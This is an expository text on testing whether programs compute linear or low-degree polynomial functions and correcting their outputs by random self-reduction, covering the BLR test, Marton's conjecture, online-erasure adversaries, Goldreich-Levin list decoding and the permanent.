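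The question becomes much harder if f returns a string of bits instead of a single bit. A table of random 20-bit strings passes a run only about once in a million, so a function that passes 1% of runs must have a lot of structure. The claim that such a function must agree with a linear function on a reasonable share of inputs is equivalent to a conjecture about sets of strings, which Imre Ruzsa attributed to Katalin Marton.

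Let A be the set of strings formed by joining each input x to its value f(x). If f is linear, the sum of any two members of A is also in A. If f passes the test with probability 1/K, this holds for a fraction 1/K of pairs. Marton's conjecture concerns a set S that is nearly closed under addition in a related sense, namely that the sums of pairs from S form a set at most K times as large as S. It states that S can then be covered by at most 2K^C shifted copies of a single subgroup no larger than S, where C is a fixed constant.

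*On a conjecture of Marton* (Gowers, Green and colleagues, 2023) proved this with C = 12, and *Improved Exponent for Marton's Conjecture in F₂ⁿ* (Liao, 2024) lowered C to 9. For K = 3, Ruzsa's original bound of 2K² · 2^(K⁴) gives about 4 · 10^25 copies, while Liao's gives 39,366. Volunteers checked the 2023 proof in the proof assistant Lean within three weeks, before it was submitted to a journal. *Marton's Conjecture in abelian groups with bounded torsion* (2024), by the same four mathematicians as the 2023 paper, extended the theorem to groups where adding any element to itself some fixed number of times gives zero.

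The theorem implies that a function that passes the linearity test with probability 1/K agrees with some linear function on at least a fraction aK^-c of inputs, where a and c are fixed positive constants. Gowers and colleagues do not work out either constant, so a user cannot yet turn an acceptance rate of 1% into a specific level of agreement.

### The trade-off between queries and soundness

A function f that has almost no correlation with any linear function passes one run of the BLR test about half the time. Each further run halves this probability and uses three more queries. Alex Samorodnitsky and Luca Trevisan found that reusing queries reduces the number needed. Their Complete Graph Test draws k random points, queries f at each point and at the sum of each pair, and checks the linearity equation for every pair. The k(k − 1)/2 checks share queries, but they detect such a function almost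 as well as the same number of independent checks.

| Points k | Queries | Acceptance probability | Same budget spent on separate BLR runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 6 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 10 | 1/64 | 1/8 |
| 5 | 15 | 1/1,024 | 1/32 |
| 10 | 55 | 1/2^45 | 1/2^18 |

No test with completeness 1 and the same number of queries can do better. Lovett (2008) proves this in *Lower Bounds for Adaptive Linearity Tests* by running the test on a random quadratic function, which is a sum of randomly chosen input bits and products of two input bits. Such a function almost certainly has very little correlation with any linear function, but its answers to the test's queries may happen to match those of a linear function.

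Suppose the test queries q = k + k(k − 1)/2 points, of which r are independent (none is a sum of others among the r) and the rest are sums of those r. A random linear function then gives one of 2^r equally likely answer patterns. A random quadratic function gives one of 2^Q equally likely patterns, which include all the linear ones, so its answers look linear with probability 2^(r − Q). Q is at most q, and Lovett shows that it is also at most r + r(r − 1)/2. If r is at least k, the bound Q ≤ q makes this probability at least 2^(k − q). If r is smaller than k, Lovett's bound makes the probability larger than 2^(k − q). Since q − k = k(k − 1)/2, the value 2^(k − q) equals the soundness that the Complete Graph Test achieves.

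Lovett's proof also covers adaptive tests, which choose each query after seeing the earlier answers. The bound holds even if q is only the average number of queries. Samorodnitsky and Trevisan had already used heavier algebraic tools to prove the bound for non-adaptive tests.

### Entries that change during the test

All these guarantees assume that the table stays fixed. Kalemaj, Raskhodnikova and Varma (2021) drop this assumption in *Sublinear-Time Computation in the Presence of Online Erasures*. In their model, an adversary answers each query honestly but may then erase up to t other entries. Even t = 1 defeats the BLR test, because the adversary can erase the value at x + y once the verifier has read f at x and y.

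They fix this by making the last query hard to predict. The verifier first queries f at a set of random points, then picks a random subset of even size and queries f at the sum of its points. If f is at distance δ from the nearest linear function, the equation for such a subset fails with probability at least δ, just as for two points. Subsets of odd size would not work. The function x₁ + 1 satisfies every equation with an odd number of points, yet it differs from every linear function on at least half of all inputs.

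*Property Testing with Online Adversaries* (Ben-Eliezer, Kelman and colleagues, 2023) simplifies and improves this test. The verifier queries 2k random points and then the sum of a random k of them. If k = 20, there are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 of the 40 points. An adversary that erases a million entries after each answer has erased at most 40 million before the last query, so the probability that it has erased the chosen sum is below 1 in 3,000. The larger subset also makes errors easier to detect, because any one of the k + 1 points in the equation may be an error. The test rejects with probability proportional to kδ while kδ is small.

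The test uses on the order of 1/δ or log t queries, whichever is larger, and this also suffices against an adversary that alters entries instead of erasing them. This number is optimal up to a constant factor. Kalemaj and colleagues prove that every such test needs more than log₂ t queries, because with fewer the adversary can erase all sums of the points queried so far. The verifier then sees values only at linearly independent points, where a random linear function can't be distinguished from random bits.

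Arora and colleagues determined how large t can be before testing becomes impossible. A test needs about 1/δ queries, so an adversary that can alter a fraction δ² of the table after each query can alter a fraction of about δ during the test. That is enough to make a function at distance δ from linear look the same as a linear one. For almost any smaller t, a test still works if it queries only independent random points, because the adversary cannot guess the next query by adding earlier ones. About n of these points determine the only linear function that could fit, and the verifier compares this function with f at about 1/δ more points.

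Linearity is unusually robust in this respect, because every point appears in a huge number of equations. Kalemaj and colleagues show that no number of queries is enough to test whether a list of numbers is sorted if the adversary erases one entry per answer. In their hard cases, each entry is out of order with only one other, and the adversary erases that one before the tester can query it. Quadratic functions fall between these two cases. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues prove that testing them takes at least on the order of (log t)² queries, and *Adversarial Low Degree Testing* (2023) gives a test that needs about (log t)^9 queries for a fixed distance.

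### Errors on the inputs that matter

Distance gives all inputs equal weight, but users rarely need all inputs equally often. Suppose a program on 100-bit inputs is wrong only when the input begins with ten zeros. It is wrong on one input in 1,024, and it passes the 32 runs described above about 91% of the time. If the user works only with small numbers, written with leading zeros, every answer is wrong. For linear functions the user can correct such errors, as the next section explains, but a passed test does not reveal them.

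Even if a linearity test draws x and y from the distribution that matters, its third query, x + y, may not be typical of that distribution. If each bit of x and y is 1 with probability 10%, each bit of x + y is 1 with probability 18%, so the third query is usually untypical. *Tolerant Linearity Testing and Locally Testable Codes*, by Kopparty and Saraf, discusses an earlier three-query test by Halevy and Kushilevitz that has this weakness. The test works for any distribution the user can sample from, but errors on untypical inputs may cause it to reject a program that is right on nearly every typical input.

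Kopparty and Saraf instead ask for a tolerant test, one that rejects with a probability roughly proportional to the error rate on typical inputs. Each useful query must then look like a typical input, and the queries together must satisfy a linear equation. They show that such a test exists when the input bits are independent and each is 1 with probability between γ and 1 − γ, using on the order of 1/γ queries.

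*Biased Linearity Testing in the 1% Regime* describes a later test by Dinur, Filmus and Harsha that needs only four queries. In the 10% example, the verifier builds the four inputs one position at a time. With probability 80% it puts a 0 in that position of all four inputs. Otherwise it picks one of the eight patterns of four bits with an even number of 1s. Each input then has the right distribution and the four sum to zero, so a linear function's answers must sum to zero as well. (A linear function with 1 added to every value also passes.)

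If the four-query test nearly always accepts, the program is close to linear on typical inputs, up to that added 1. But unlike with uniform inputs, a modest acceptance rate may not be evidence of linearity. Some functions pass with a probability that stays a fixed amount above 1/2 as n grows, even though their correlation with every linear function shrinks to zero. Ruling this out takes more queries, because at least one query must be independent of each of the others, taken one at a time. Let p be the probability that a bit is 1, with p at most 1/2, and suppose the independent query has a 1 in some position. Since the bits in that position have an even sum, at least one of the other k − 1 queries must also have a 1 there. Each does so with probability p, so (k − 1) · p must be at least 1, and k must be at least 1 + 1/p. This minimum is three for uniform bits, which is the number the BLR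 test uses, and eleven for bits that are 1 with probability 10%.

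## Recovering correct values from a mostly correct oracle

A program that passes the linearity test can still be wrong at the input its user needs, and repeating the query returns the same answer. But if the program is close to linear, the user can compute the correct value from its answers at other inputs.

Suppose f agrees with a linear function g on all but a fraction δ of inputs. To find g(x), the user takes these steps.

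1. Draw r uniformly at random from all inputs.
2. Query f at x + r and at r, and record f(x + r) − f(r) as one vote.
3. Repeat with a fresh r each time, and return the most common vote.

Since g is linear, g(x + r) − g(r) = g(x), so a vote is right whenever f equals g at both queried points. The point r is uniform, and so is x + r, because each point z equals x + r for exactly one r, namely z − x. Therefore f is wrong at each queried point with probability δ, and the vote is wrong with probability at most 2δ. This bound holds for every fixed x, including those where f is wrong. O'Donnell and Tan prove it for functions on bits.

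The three-bit function from the section on the linearity test equals x₁ + x₂ everywhere except at 100, where it returns 0 instead of 1. These are the votes for its value at 100:

| r | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(100 + r) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| f(r) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Vote | **0** | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

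Six of the eight votes give the right value, 1. The two wrong votes come from r = 000 and r = 100, the only choices that query the faulty entry.

At δ = 5%, a single vote is wrong up to 10% of the time, which is worse than the oracle's average error rate, so the improvement comes from taking repeated votes.

| Votes | Queries | Largest error probability at δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 6 | 2.8% |
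| 11 | 22 | 0.03% |
| 23 | 46 | less than 1 in 1,000,000 |

This also corrects the program on 100-bit inputs that is wrong whenever the input begins with ten zeros. The program's distance from linear is 1/1,024, so a vote errs with probability at most 1/512. When x is one of the inputs where the program is wrong, every vote is right, because r and x + r either both begin with ten zeros or both do not, and two wrong bits cancel.

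The number of queries does not depend on the length of the input. *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions*, a set of MIT lecture notes, points out that learning the whole function would take many more queries, at least 100 for inputs of 100 bits. A user who needs many values may still prefer to learn the function. The user can take 23 votes, each using two queries, for every one of the 100 strings that contain a single 1. These 4,600 queries recover every coefficient with probability above 99.99%, after which the user no longer needs the program.

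### The threshold at one quarter

The guarantee requires 2δ to be below 1/2, so that right votes outnumber wrong ones. The user needs far more votes when δ is close to 1/4. Five votes bring the error below 1% at δ = 5%, but the user needs about 3,400 at δ = 24%.

At δ = 1/4 the vote can fail. The product x₁ · x₂ is at distance 1/4 from three linear functions, and at each of the inputs 01, 10 and 11, two values of r give 0 and two give 1. No other procedure could break these ties, because the table does not show which of the three functions its maker intended.

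### Random self-reducibility

The correction works because a linear function's value at any x can be computed from its values at two points that are each uniformly random. Many other functions have a similar property, called **random self-reducibility**. In Warmbrand's definition, a function f has this property if f(x) is easy to compute from x, a fixed number c of points a₁, …, a_c that are easy to generate from x, and the values of f at those points. Each point must be random on its own, but the points together may determine x, as x + r and r do when c = 2.

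The general corrector queries the program at c such points, combines the answers into one vote, and repeats. If the program errs on at most a fraction 1/(4c) of inputs, then with probability at least 3/4 all c answers are right, which makes the vote right too. Warmbrand's list of functions that can be corrected this way includes integer and modular multiplication, modular exponentiation, and the multiplication of matrices and of polynomials over a finite field. The values of a low-degree polynomial can also be corrected, with more queries per vote.

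If a function is random self-reducible, the corrector turns a fast program that computes it on nearly all inputs into a fast randomised program that computes it on every input. The function therefore can't be easy on nearly all inputs and hard on the few that remain. Complexity theorists call this kind of argument a worst-case to average-case reduction.

### Why few rejections imply a linear function

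So far we have assumed that a linear function g close to f exists. For functions on bits, the Fourier proof shows that it does when the test rarely rejects. For other groups, we can prove this from the votes themselves. Magniez, in *Multi-Linearity Self-Testing with Relative Error*, credits Don Coppersmith with this kind of analysis. The version below follows *SelfTestingCorrecting*, a wiki page that Neal Young last edited in 2004. It assumes a rejection probability of at most 9%, but the same steps work up to 2/9.

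Suppose the test rejects f with probability ρ < 2/9, and that addition in the group is commutative. For each x, define g(x) as the most common value of f(x + r) − f(r) over all r. We must show that one value is clearly the most common at every x, that g is linear, and that g is close to f.

Fix any x and draw two independent random points r and s. The votes from r and s agree if both of these equations hold:

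f(x + r) + f(s) = f(x + r + s)

f(r) + f(x + s) = f(x + r + s).

For a fixed x and independent, uniformly random r and s, the two votes f(x + r) − f(r) and f(x + s) − f(s) agree whenever f(x + r) + f(s) = f(x + r + s) and f(x + s) + f(r) = f(x + r + s). Each equation is a run of the linearity test on a pair of independent, uniformly random points, so each fails with the test's rejection probability ρ. The two votes therefore agree with probability at least 1 − 2ρ, which is more than 5/9 when ρ < 2/9.

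Let p be the winner's share of the votes at x. The probability that two random votes agree is the sum of the squares of all the shares. This sum exceeds 5/9 and is at most p, so p exceeds 5/9. The other shares add up to 1 − p, so the sum is also at most p² + (1 − p)². That expression increases with p when p is above 1/2, and it equals 5/9 at p = 2/3. Since the sum exceeds 5/9, the winner has more than two thirds of the votes at every x.

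To show that g is linear, take any x and y, and consider three equations for a random r:

g(x) = f(x + y + r) − f(y + r)

g(y) = f(y + r) − f(r)

g(x + y) = f(x + y + r) − f(r).

Each of the three equations holds when one random vote matches the winner, so each fails with probability below 1/3. The probability that at least one fails is therefore below 1, so all three hold for some r. For that r, adding the equations for g(x) and g(y) cancels f(y + r) and leaves the expression for g(x + y), which gives g(x) + g(y) = g(x + y). One such r is enough for each pair x, y because the values of g don't depend on r.

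The last step is to bound the fraction d of inputs on which f and g differ. If f(x) differs from g(x), fewer than a third of the votes at x equal f(x), so the test rejects with probability above 2/3 when it draws x as one of its points. The test's overall rejection probability ρ is therefore at least 2d/3, so d is at most 1.5ρ. The theorem is usually stated with the weaker bound 2ρ, which needs only a simple majority at each x.

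Coppersmith's function f rounds integers modulo 9 to the nearest multiple of 3. Its rejection probability is exactly 2/9, and it shows why the proof does not extend to that value. At x = 1, six of the nine votes are 0 and three are 3, so 0 wins with exactly two thirds of the votes. At x = 2, six votes are 3 and three are 0. The voted function g therefore has g(1) = 0 and g(2) = 3, although linearity requires g(2) = g(1) + g(1) = 0. Voting has returned f unchanged.

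The proof also bounds the correction's error in terms of the test's rejection probability. If the test rejects with probability 1%, the winning value gets at least 98.9% of the votes at every input, so a single vote is wrong at most 1.1% of the time.

### Testing and correcting as a pair

A **self-testing/correcting pair** consists of a tester and a corrector. With high probability, the tester passes any program with an error rate of at most ε₁ and fails any program with a rate of ε₂ or more. The corrector must work at every error rate up to ε₂. A program between the two limits may pass or fail, but if it passes, the corrector still works. For linear functions on bits, 32 runs of the linearity test take 96 queries and correcting one value with 11 votes takes 22, for a total of 118. The program needs testing only once, so each further value takes 22 queries.

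Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld built such pairs for several numerical functions. Warmbrand gives the programs for modular multiplication, where P should return the remainder of x · y after division by R. The inputs are integers from 0 to R · 2^n − 1, which the user adds modulo R · 2^n. Since this modulus is a multiple of R, wrapping around does not change remainders modulo R.

To correct P at x and y, the user splits each number at random, x into x₁ + x₂ and y into y₁ + y₂, and adds up P's answers for the four products of a part of x with a part of y. Take R = 100 and n = 3, so that inputs run from 0 to 799, and suppose the user wants 37 · 58 modulo 100. One random split is 37 = 512 + 325 and 58 = 209 + 649, both modulo 800. A correct program returns these remainders:

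| Query | Remainder modulo 100 |
|---|---|
| 512 · 209 | 8 |
| 512 · 649 | 88 |
| 325 · 209 | 25 |
| 325 · 649 | 25 |

The four answers add up to 146, or 46 modulo 100, which is correct because 37 · 58 = 2,146. The user has only added and subtracted, and never queried P for 37 · 58. Each query is a uniformly random pair, so if P is wrong on at most 1/16 of pairs, all four answers are right with probability at least 3/4. Warmbrand's formula gives 56 rounds, or 224 calls, for 99% confidence.

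The tester makes two kinds of check with a random y. The additive check compares P(x₁, y) + P(x₂, y) with P(x₁ + x₂, y). The neighbour check, like the one for the remainder function, raises the first input by 1 and tests whether P's answer rises by the right amount, here y. For 99% confidence, the tester makes 6,903 additive checks and rejects P if more than 1 in 144 of them fail. Each additive check calls P three times, so if P's error rate is 1/864 or less, on average at most 1 in 288 checks fail, which is half the threshold.

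Warmbrand's version allows up to a quarter of the neighbour checks to fail, which is too many. Suppose R is a large prime and a program returns 0 whenever y lies in a particular tenth of its range, but is otherwise correct. It satisfies every additive equation and fails only about 10% of the neighbour checks, so it passes. Yet it is wrong on about 10% of inputs, well above the 1/16 that the corrector can handle. The user can fix this by making as many neighbour checks as additive ones and applying the same limit of 1 in 144.

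When programs compute with real numbers, rounding makes even a good program violate the equations slightly. Testers for such programs therefore accept small deviations and use the median of the votes instead of the most common one. The resulting function is only approximately linear, so the proof must also show that it is close to an exactly linear function. Magniez explains that such a linear function may not exist if the allowed deviation grows in proportion to the inputs. For example, the function x · log₂(|x| + 1) then satisfies the additive equation within the permitted error but moves arbitrarily far from every linear function. His test avoids this by first multiplying small inputs by a power of 2 and checking that the output grows by the same factor.

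### Checking a single output

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan had earlier proposed **program checkers**, which judge one output of a program P instead of the whole program. Mori and Itoh (1994) give the definition in *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers*. A checker receives an input x and may query P at any inputs. If P is right everywhere, the checker must accept with probability at least 2/3. If P(x) is wrong, it must reject with probability at least 2/3. If P(x) is right but P is wrong elsewhere, the checker may accept or reject. Freivalds's check of a matrix product satisfies this definition without further queries to P.

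Unlike a checker that rejects, a corrector supplies the right answer. A tester and a corrector together can therefore serve as a checker. The user tests P and, if it passes, computes the corrected value at x and accepts if that value equals P(x). If P(x) is wrong, either P has so many errors that it probably fails the test, or the corrector probably returns a value different from P(x).

A user can also turn a checker into a self-tester by running it on many random inputs and failing P if the checker rejects too often. This tester is only guaranteed to pass perfect programs, because a checker may reject a program's right answers if the program is wrong on other inputs. Mori and Itoh use testing/correcting pairs to build more flexible testers, whose limits ε₁ and ε₂ can be as close together as the user likes.

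Mori and Itoh prove that, if one-way permutations exist, some function has a checker but no corrector. A one-way permutation π rearranges the n-bit strings and is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Their function takes three n-bit strings y, p and z. Its value is 0 unless z is all zeros, in which case it is the sum, modulo 2, of the bits of π⁻¹(y) in the positions where p has a 1.

The function is hard to compute only when z is all zeros, which is true of a fraction 1/2^n of inputs. A program that returns 1 on those inputs and 0 on all others has an error rate below 1/2^n, or less than 10^-30 for n = 100. If a corrector existed, it would turn this program into one that is right on every input and could find π⁻¹(y) bit by bit, which contradicts the assumption that π is hard to invert. A checker, by contrast, is easy to build. When z is all zeros, it queries P for each bit of π⁻¹(y), applies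 π to the resulting string and rejects unless it gets y. If it gets y, the string is right, and the checker can compute the correct answer and compare it with P's.

### When more than a quarter of the answers are wrong

For a fixed y, the bit in this example is a linear function of p. In 1989, Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin found a way to recover such functions from oracles that are right only slightly more than half the time. Some margin above one half is necessary, because a table of random bits also agrees with any given linear function on about half of all inputs.

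If an oracle is right on 60% of inputs, up to 25 linear functions may fit it equally well, so the user can at best recover a short list that includes the right one. Recovering such a list is called list decoding. Kopparty and Saraf (2012), in *Local list-decoding and testing of random linear codes from high-error*, describe Goldreich and Levin's algorithm as the first local list-decoder for any code. Such a decoder returns a set of small procedures, each of which computes one candidate function at any input from a few queries.

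The two-query vote is too weak here because it relies on the oracle being correct at both x + r and r. Goldreich and Levin's approach guesses g(r) instead of querying the oracle at r. Because g is linear, guesses at a few points determine g at all their sums, which avoids the infeasible task of guessing separately at thousands of points. A standard version for an oracle that agrees with g on 60% of inputs works as follows.

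1. Draw 12 random points, and go through all 4,096 ways of assigning a bit to each. One of these assignments gives the true values of g.
2. For each of the 4,095 non-empty subsets of the 12 points, compute the sum s of its points, and add up the assigned bits to get the presumed value of g(s).
3. Query f at x + s, subtract the presumed g(s), and count the result as one vote for g(x).

Under the right assignment, a vote is wrong only if f is wrong at x + s, which happens with probability at most 40%. The 4,095 sums are not fully independent, but any two of them are, which is enough to apply Chebyshev's inequality, a general bound on how likely an average is to fall far from its expected value. The chance of a wrong majority is therefore at most 0.6%. All assignments use the same 4,095 queries. The user can discard most of the wrong assignments by comparing the candidates they produce with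 f at random inputs.

Choosing among the remaining candidates requires outside information. With a one-way permutation π, the user applies π to each candidate for π⁻¹(y) and keeps the one that gives y. A program that predicts the bit for 60% of all p would therefore let its user reverse π at y. So if π is hard to reverse, no efficient program can predict this bit noticeably better than a coin toss.

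Kopparty and Saraf extend list decoding to tables that give the values of a linear function at only a small, random-looking set of points. To estimate the value at another point x, they write x as a sum of two points in the set and add the two table entries. Each step lowers the agreement with the linear function from 1/2 + ε to 1/2 + 2ε², for instance from 60% to 52%. The number of queries does not grow with the size of the table, but finding the two points can take a long time.

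### Linear maps with a known matrix

The user has more information when the linear map is known but slow to compute. An n × n matrix M over a finite field defines the map from x to Mx. Computing Mx directly takes about n² operations, but many structured matrices have much faster programs. In *Improved Quantum Random Self-Reduction for Linear Problems*, Asadi, Hirahara and Shimizu (2026) ask how to compute Mx for every x in fewer than n² operations, using an oracle that returns Mz correctly for only a fraction ε of inputs z, where ε may be as small as 1%. The two-query vote solves the problem when ε is above 3/4.

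For smaller ε, the user needs some access to M. If M is a matrix over the two-element field and only its first row is non-zero, an oracle that always returns the zero vector is right on half of all inputs. This holds whatever the row contains, so the user learns nothing about it from the oracle's answers.

The inputs with correct answers form a set A that may have no visible structure. Even so, the Bogolyubov–Ruzsa lemma from additive combinatorics guarantees that every vector in some large subspace V can be written as sums and differences of enough members of A. For any v in V, the user can choose random inputs that add and subtract to v, then combine the oracle's answers with the same signs. With a small but fixed probability, all the inputs lie in A and the result is Mv. Repeating this gives a list of candidates for Mv, most of them wrong.

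To find the correct candidate, the user picks a position where two candidates differ and computes that entry of Mv from the corresponding row of M, which takes about n operations. At least one of the two candidates is wrong at that position, and the user discards any that is. This never eliminates the correct candidate. Selecting from K candidates takes about K · n operations in total.

This leaves inputs outside V, and the user does not know V. The algorithm gradually enlarges the space it can handle by finding vectors outside it and computing their products with M. To find them, it must detect when a computed product is wrong. On an ordinary computer, checking one matrix-vector product from scratch takes about as long as computing it. Asadi and colleagues use a quantum search to find wrong products faster. The table gives their running time for an oracle that takes about n steps per query,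 omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Running time | For n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct multiplication | n² | 10^12 |
| Earlier quantum algorithm (2024) | n^(3/2) | 10^9 |
| Asadi and colleagues (2026) | n^(4/3) | 10^8 |

The advantage over the 2024 algorithm shrinks as the oracle gets slower, and disappears when each query takes n^(3/2) steps. The new algorithm also needs an oracle that a quantum computer can query at many inputs in superposition. Asadi and colleagues disclose that ChatGPT 5.5 suggested the algorithm and the proof strategy, which they verified and simplified.

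In separate work from 2026, Hirahara and Shimizu gave a method for classical computers that runs almost as fast as the oracle, but it needs advice. This is a short string of information about the matrix and the oracle that someone must supply in advance. They also proved that over small fields, every classical method that takes fewer than about n² steps needs such advice.

The difficulty comes from wrong answers that look like right ones. Asadi and colleagues also consider an oracle that returns Mz for a fraction ε of inputs and reports failure on the rest. Then an ordinary computer needs no advice and, for a fixed ε, takes little more time than one oracle query. If the algorithm cannot compute the product for some vector, it splits the vector into two halves and tries each half, then repeats this on a half that fails. It stops when both halves succeed or a single non-zero entry remains,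 in which case it reads the product directly from a column of M. Each repair enlarges the space of inputs that the algorithm can handle, and since V is already large, a few repairs suffice.

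## Extending the test and the correction to polynomials

A linear function of n variables holds little data, since n coefficients determine it. Polynomials can represent any table of values, and both the linearity test and the voting correction extend to them. The **degree** of a polynomial is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any term, counting repetitions, so x²y + 5x has degree 3.

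### Turning a table into a polynomial

Take a table with the entries 2, 3, 0 and 4 at the positions (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). To extend it over the integers modulo 5, multiply each entry by an expression that is 1 at its own position and 0 at the other three, and add the results:

f(x, y) = 2(1 − x)(1 − y) + 3(1 − x)y + 0 · x(1 − y) + 4xy = 2 + 3x + y + 3xy.

This degree-2 polynomial is the table's **low-degree extension**. It has a value at each of the 25 pairs of field elements, and the original entries are in the upper left corner.

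| f(x, y) | y = 0 | y = 1 | y = 2 | y = 3 | y = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **x = 0** | **2** | **3** | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **x = 1** | **0** | **4** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **x = 2** | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| **x = 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **x = 4** | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Each entry in the small table affects most of the larger table. Changing the 4 to a 0 adds xy to the polynomial, which alters every value where x and y are both non-zero, or 16 of the 25. A verifier that compares the two small tables at one random place notices the change with probability 1/4. Comparing their extensions instead raises the probability to 16/25.

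This is a case of the **Schwartz–Zippel lemma**: two different polynomials of degree at most d over a field F agree on at most a fraction d/|F| of inputs, where |F| is the number of field elements. The proof for d < |F| uses their difference, a non-zero polynomial of some degree e ≤ d. There is a direction h at which its terms of degree e do not add up to zero. The lines in direction h fill the whole space without overlapping. On each line, the difference is a polynomial of degree exactly e in one variable, so it is zero at no more than e of the line's |F| points.

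Larger tables can be extended in the same way. In a table with a million entries, six decimal digits specify each position, so the extension has six variables, degree at most 9 in each and total degree at most 54. Over a field of 1,009 elements, the extensions of two different tables agree on at most about 5% of inputs. However, the extended table has about 10^18 entries.

### Correction along a random line

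Suppose an oracle f takes a list of m field elements as input and agrees with a polynomial g of degree d on all but a fraction δ of inputs. *Lecture 16* (Redlich and Saraf, 2007), notes on a lecture by Madhu Sudan, credits Beaver and Feigenbaum, and Lipton, with the first work on recovering g(x) from f at a chosen x.

1. Draw h uniformly at random from all inputs.
2. Query f at the d + 1 points x + h, x + 2h, …, x + (d + 1)h.
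3. Find the polynomial q of degree at most d in one variable t that takes these values at t = 1, …, d + 1, and return q(0).

The points x + th form a line through x, and g(x + th) is a polynomial in t of degree at most d. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points, so only one fits d + 1 given values. If all the answers are right, the polynomial q(t) fitted to them therefore equals g(x + th), and q(0) = g(x).

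In a prime field the last step is a fixed formula, whose coefficients come from Pascal's triangle with alternating signs. For degree 3 it is

g(x) = 4g(x + h) − 6g(x + 2h) + 4g(x + 3h) − g(x + 4h).

For example, a user who wants the value of the polynomial a²b modulo 7 at (2, 3) might draw h = (1, 2). The four query points are then (3, 5), (4, 0), (5, 2) and (6, 4), where the polynomial has the values 3, 0, 1 and 4. The formula gives 12 − 0 + 4 − 4 = 12, which is 5 modulo 7. Calculating the value directly gives the same result, since 2² · 3 = 12.

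For any nonzero t, the point x + th is uniformly random, so f is wrong there with probability δ. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of the d + 1 answers is wrong is at most (d + 1)δ. For degree 3 and δ = 2%, a single vote takes four queries and is wrong at most 8% of the time. The majority of eleven votes takes 44 queries and is wrong less than 0.01% of the time.

Right votes are certain to outnumber wrong ones only if (d + 1)δ is below 1/2, so the error rate must be below 12.5% for degree 3 and below about 2.4% for degree 20. A user can tolerate more errors by querying more points on each line and looking for a polynomial that fits most of the answers rather than all of them. If the oracle is right on far fewer than half of its inputs, several polynomials may fit, as with linear functions. For this case, *Improved Low Degree Testing* (1997) gives a method for producing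 a short list of randomised programs, one of which is very likely right at every input.

Correction also needs an oracle that answers over the whole field. If f is defined only on inputs whose coordinates are all 0 or 1, a random line through x almost always includes points where f has no value. Two polynomials of degree d may also differ on only 1/2^d of these inputs, as the zero polynomial and the product of d variables do. *Local decoding and testing of polynomials over grids* (Bafna, Srinivasan and Sudan, 2017) shows that testing with few queries still works on such inputs, but correction can fail.

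### The permanent on most matrices and on all

Lipton applied the line method to the permanent. The permanent of an n × n matrix is a sum of products, each of which multiplies n entries, one from each row and one from each column. The sum includes every such choice of entries. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad + bc. The determinant has the same products, half of them with a minus sign, and takes only about n³ steps to compute. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for the permanent. Such an algorithm would also give a fast way to count the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

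The permanent of an n × n matrix is a sum of products of n entries each, so it is a polynomial of degree n in the n² entries. Suppose a program computes permanents modulo a prime p larger than n + 1. To find the permanent of a matrix M, the user draws a random matrix X, runs the program on M + X, M + 2X, …, M + (n + 1)X, and interpolates from the n + 1 answers to get the value at M. If the program is wrong on at most a fraction 1/(3(n + 1)) of matrices, the result is right with probability at least 2/3 for every M. For 20 × 20 matrices, the program can be wrong on about 1.6% of them.

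A fast program for nearly all matrices would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for all of them. If no such algorithm exists, every fast program must fail on more than 1/(3(n + 1)) of matrices for some sizes n. Later researchers showed that a program that is right on only a small fraction of matrices would also give such an algorithm, provided p is large and the fraction shrinks no faster than a fixed power of 1/n.

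The argument applies to matrices with uniformly random entries modulo p. It does not show that the permanent is hard for typical 0/1 matrices, because M + tX is not such a matrix. The choice of p also matters, because modulo 2 the permanent equals the determinant (since −1 = 1) and is therefore easy to compute, as Redlich and Saraf point out. Because the permanent is a polynomial, a prover can also convince a verifier of its value, using an idea closely related to the sum-check protocol.

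### Testing for low degree

Before relying on the correction, the user must check that f is close to some polynomial of degree d. Any values at d + 1 different points fit such a polynomial, so a test that always accepts true polynomials needs at least d + 2 queries. The test in Ronitt Rubinfeld and Madhu Sudan's *Robust Characterizations of Polynomials with Applications to Program Testing* (1996) uses exactly d + 2.

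1. Draw two inputs x and h, independently and uniformly at random.
2. Query f at the d + 2 points x, x + h, …, x + (d + 1)h.
3. Accept if the answers fit a polynomial of degree at most d along this line.

In a prime field, step 3 is again a single equation. For degree 3, it is

f(x) − 4f(x + h) + 6f(x + 2h) − 4f(x + 3h) + f(x + 4h) = 0.

The equation comes from repeatedly subtracting consecutive values. For the squares 0, 1, 4, 9, the first round gives 1, 3, 5, the second gives 2, 2, and the third gives 0. Each round lowers the degree by one, so d + 1 rounds turn any polynomial of degree d into zero.

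For degree 1, the equation is f(x) + f(x + 2h) = 2f(x + h). Like the linearity test, this test compares f at three points that are each random but together satisfy a relation. It also accepts linear functions with a nonzero constant added, which the linearity test rejects.

The spacing h has to be random. Wu notes in *Rubinfeld-Sudan low degree test* that checking consecutive points x, x + 1, …, x + d + 1 does not give a reliable test, even though a function of one variable that passes at every x must be a polynomial of degree d. Let f be 0 on the first half of a field of 1,009 elements and 1 on the second half. For degree 3, the check fails only when its five points straddle one of the two jumps between 0 and 1, which happens for 8 of the 1,009 starting points. Yet f differs from every polynomial of degree 3 on nearly half of all inputs. With a random spacing, the five points often fall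 in both halves.

Goldreich (2016) proves in *Lecture Notes on Low Degree Tests* that, over a prime field with more than 2d elements, if a function is at distance at least δ from every polynomial of degree d, the test rejects it with probability at least δ/2 or 1/(2(d + 2)²), whichever is smaller.

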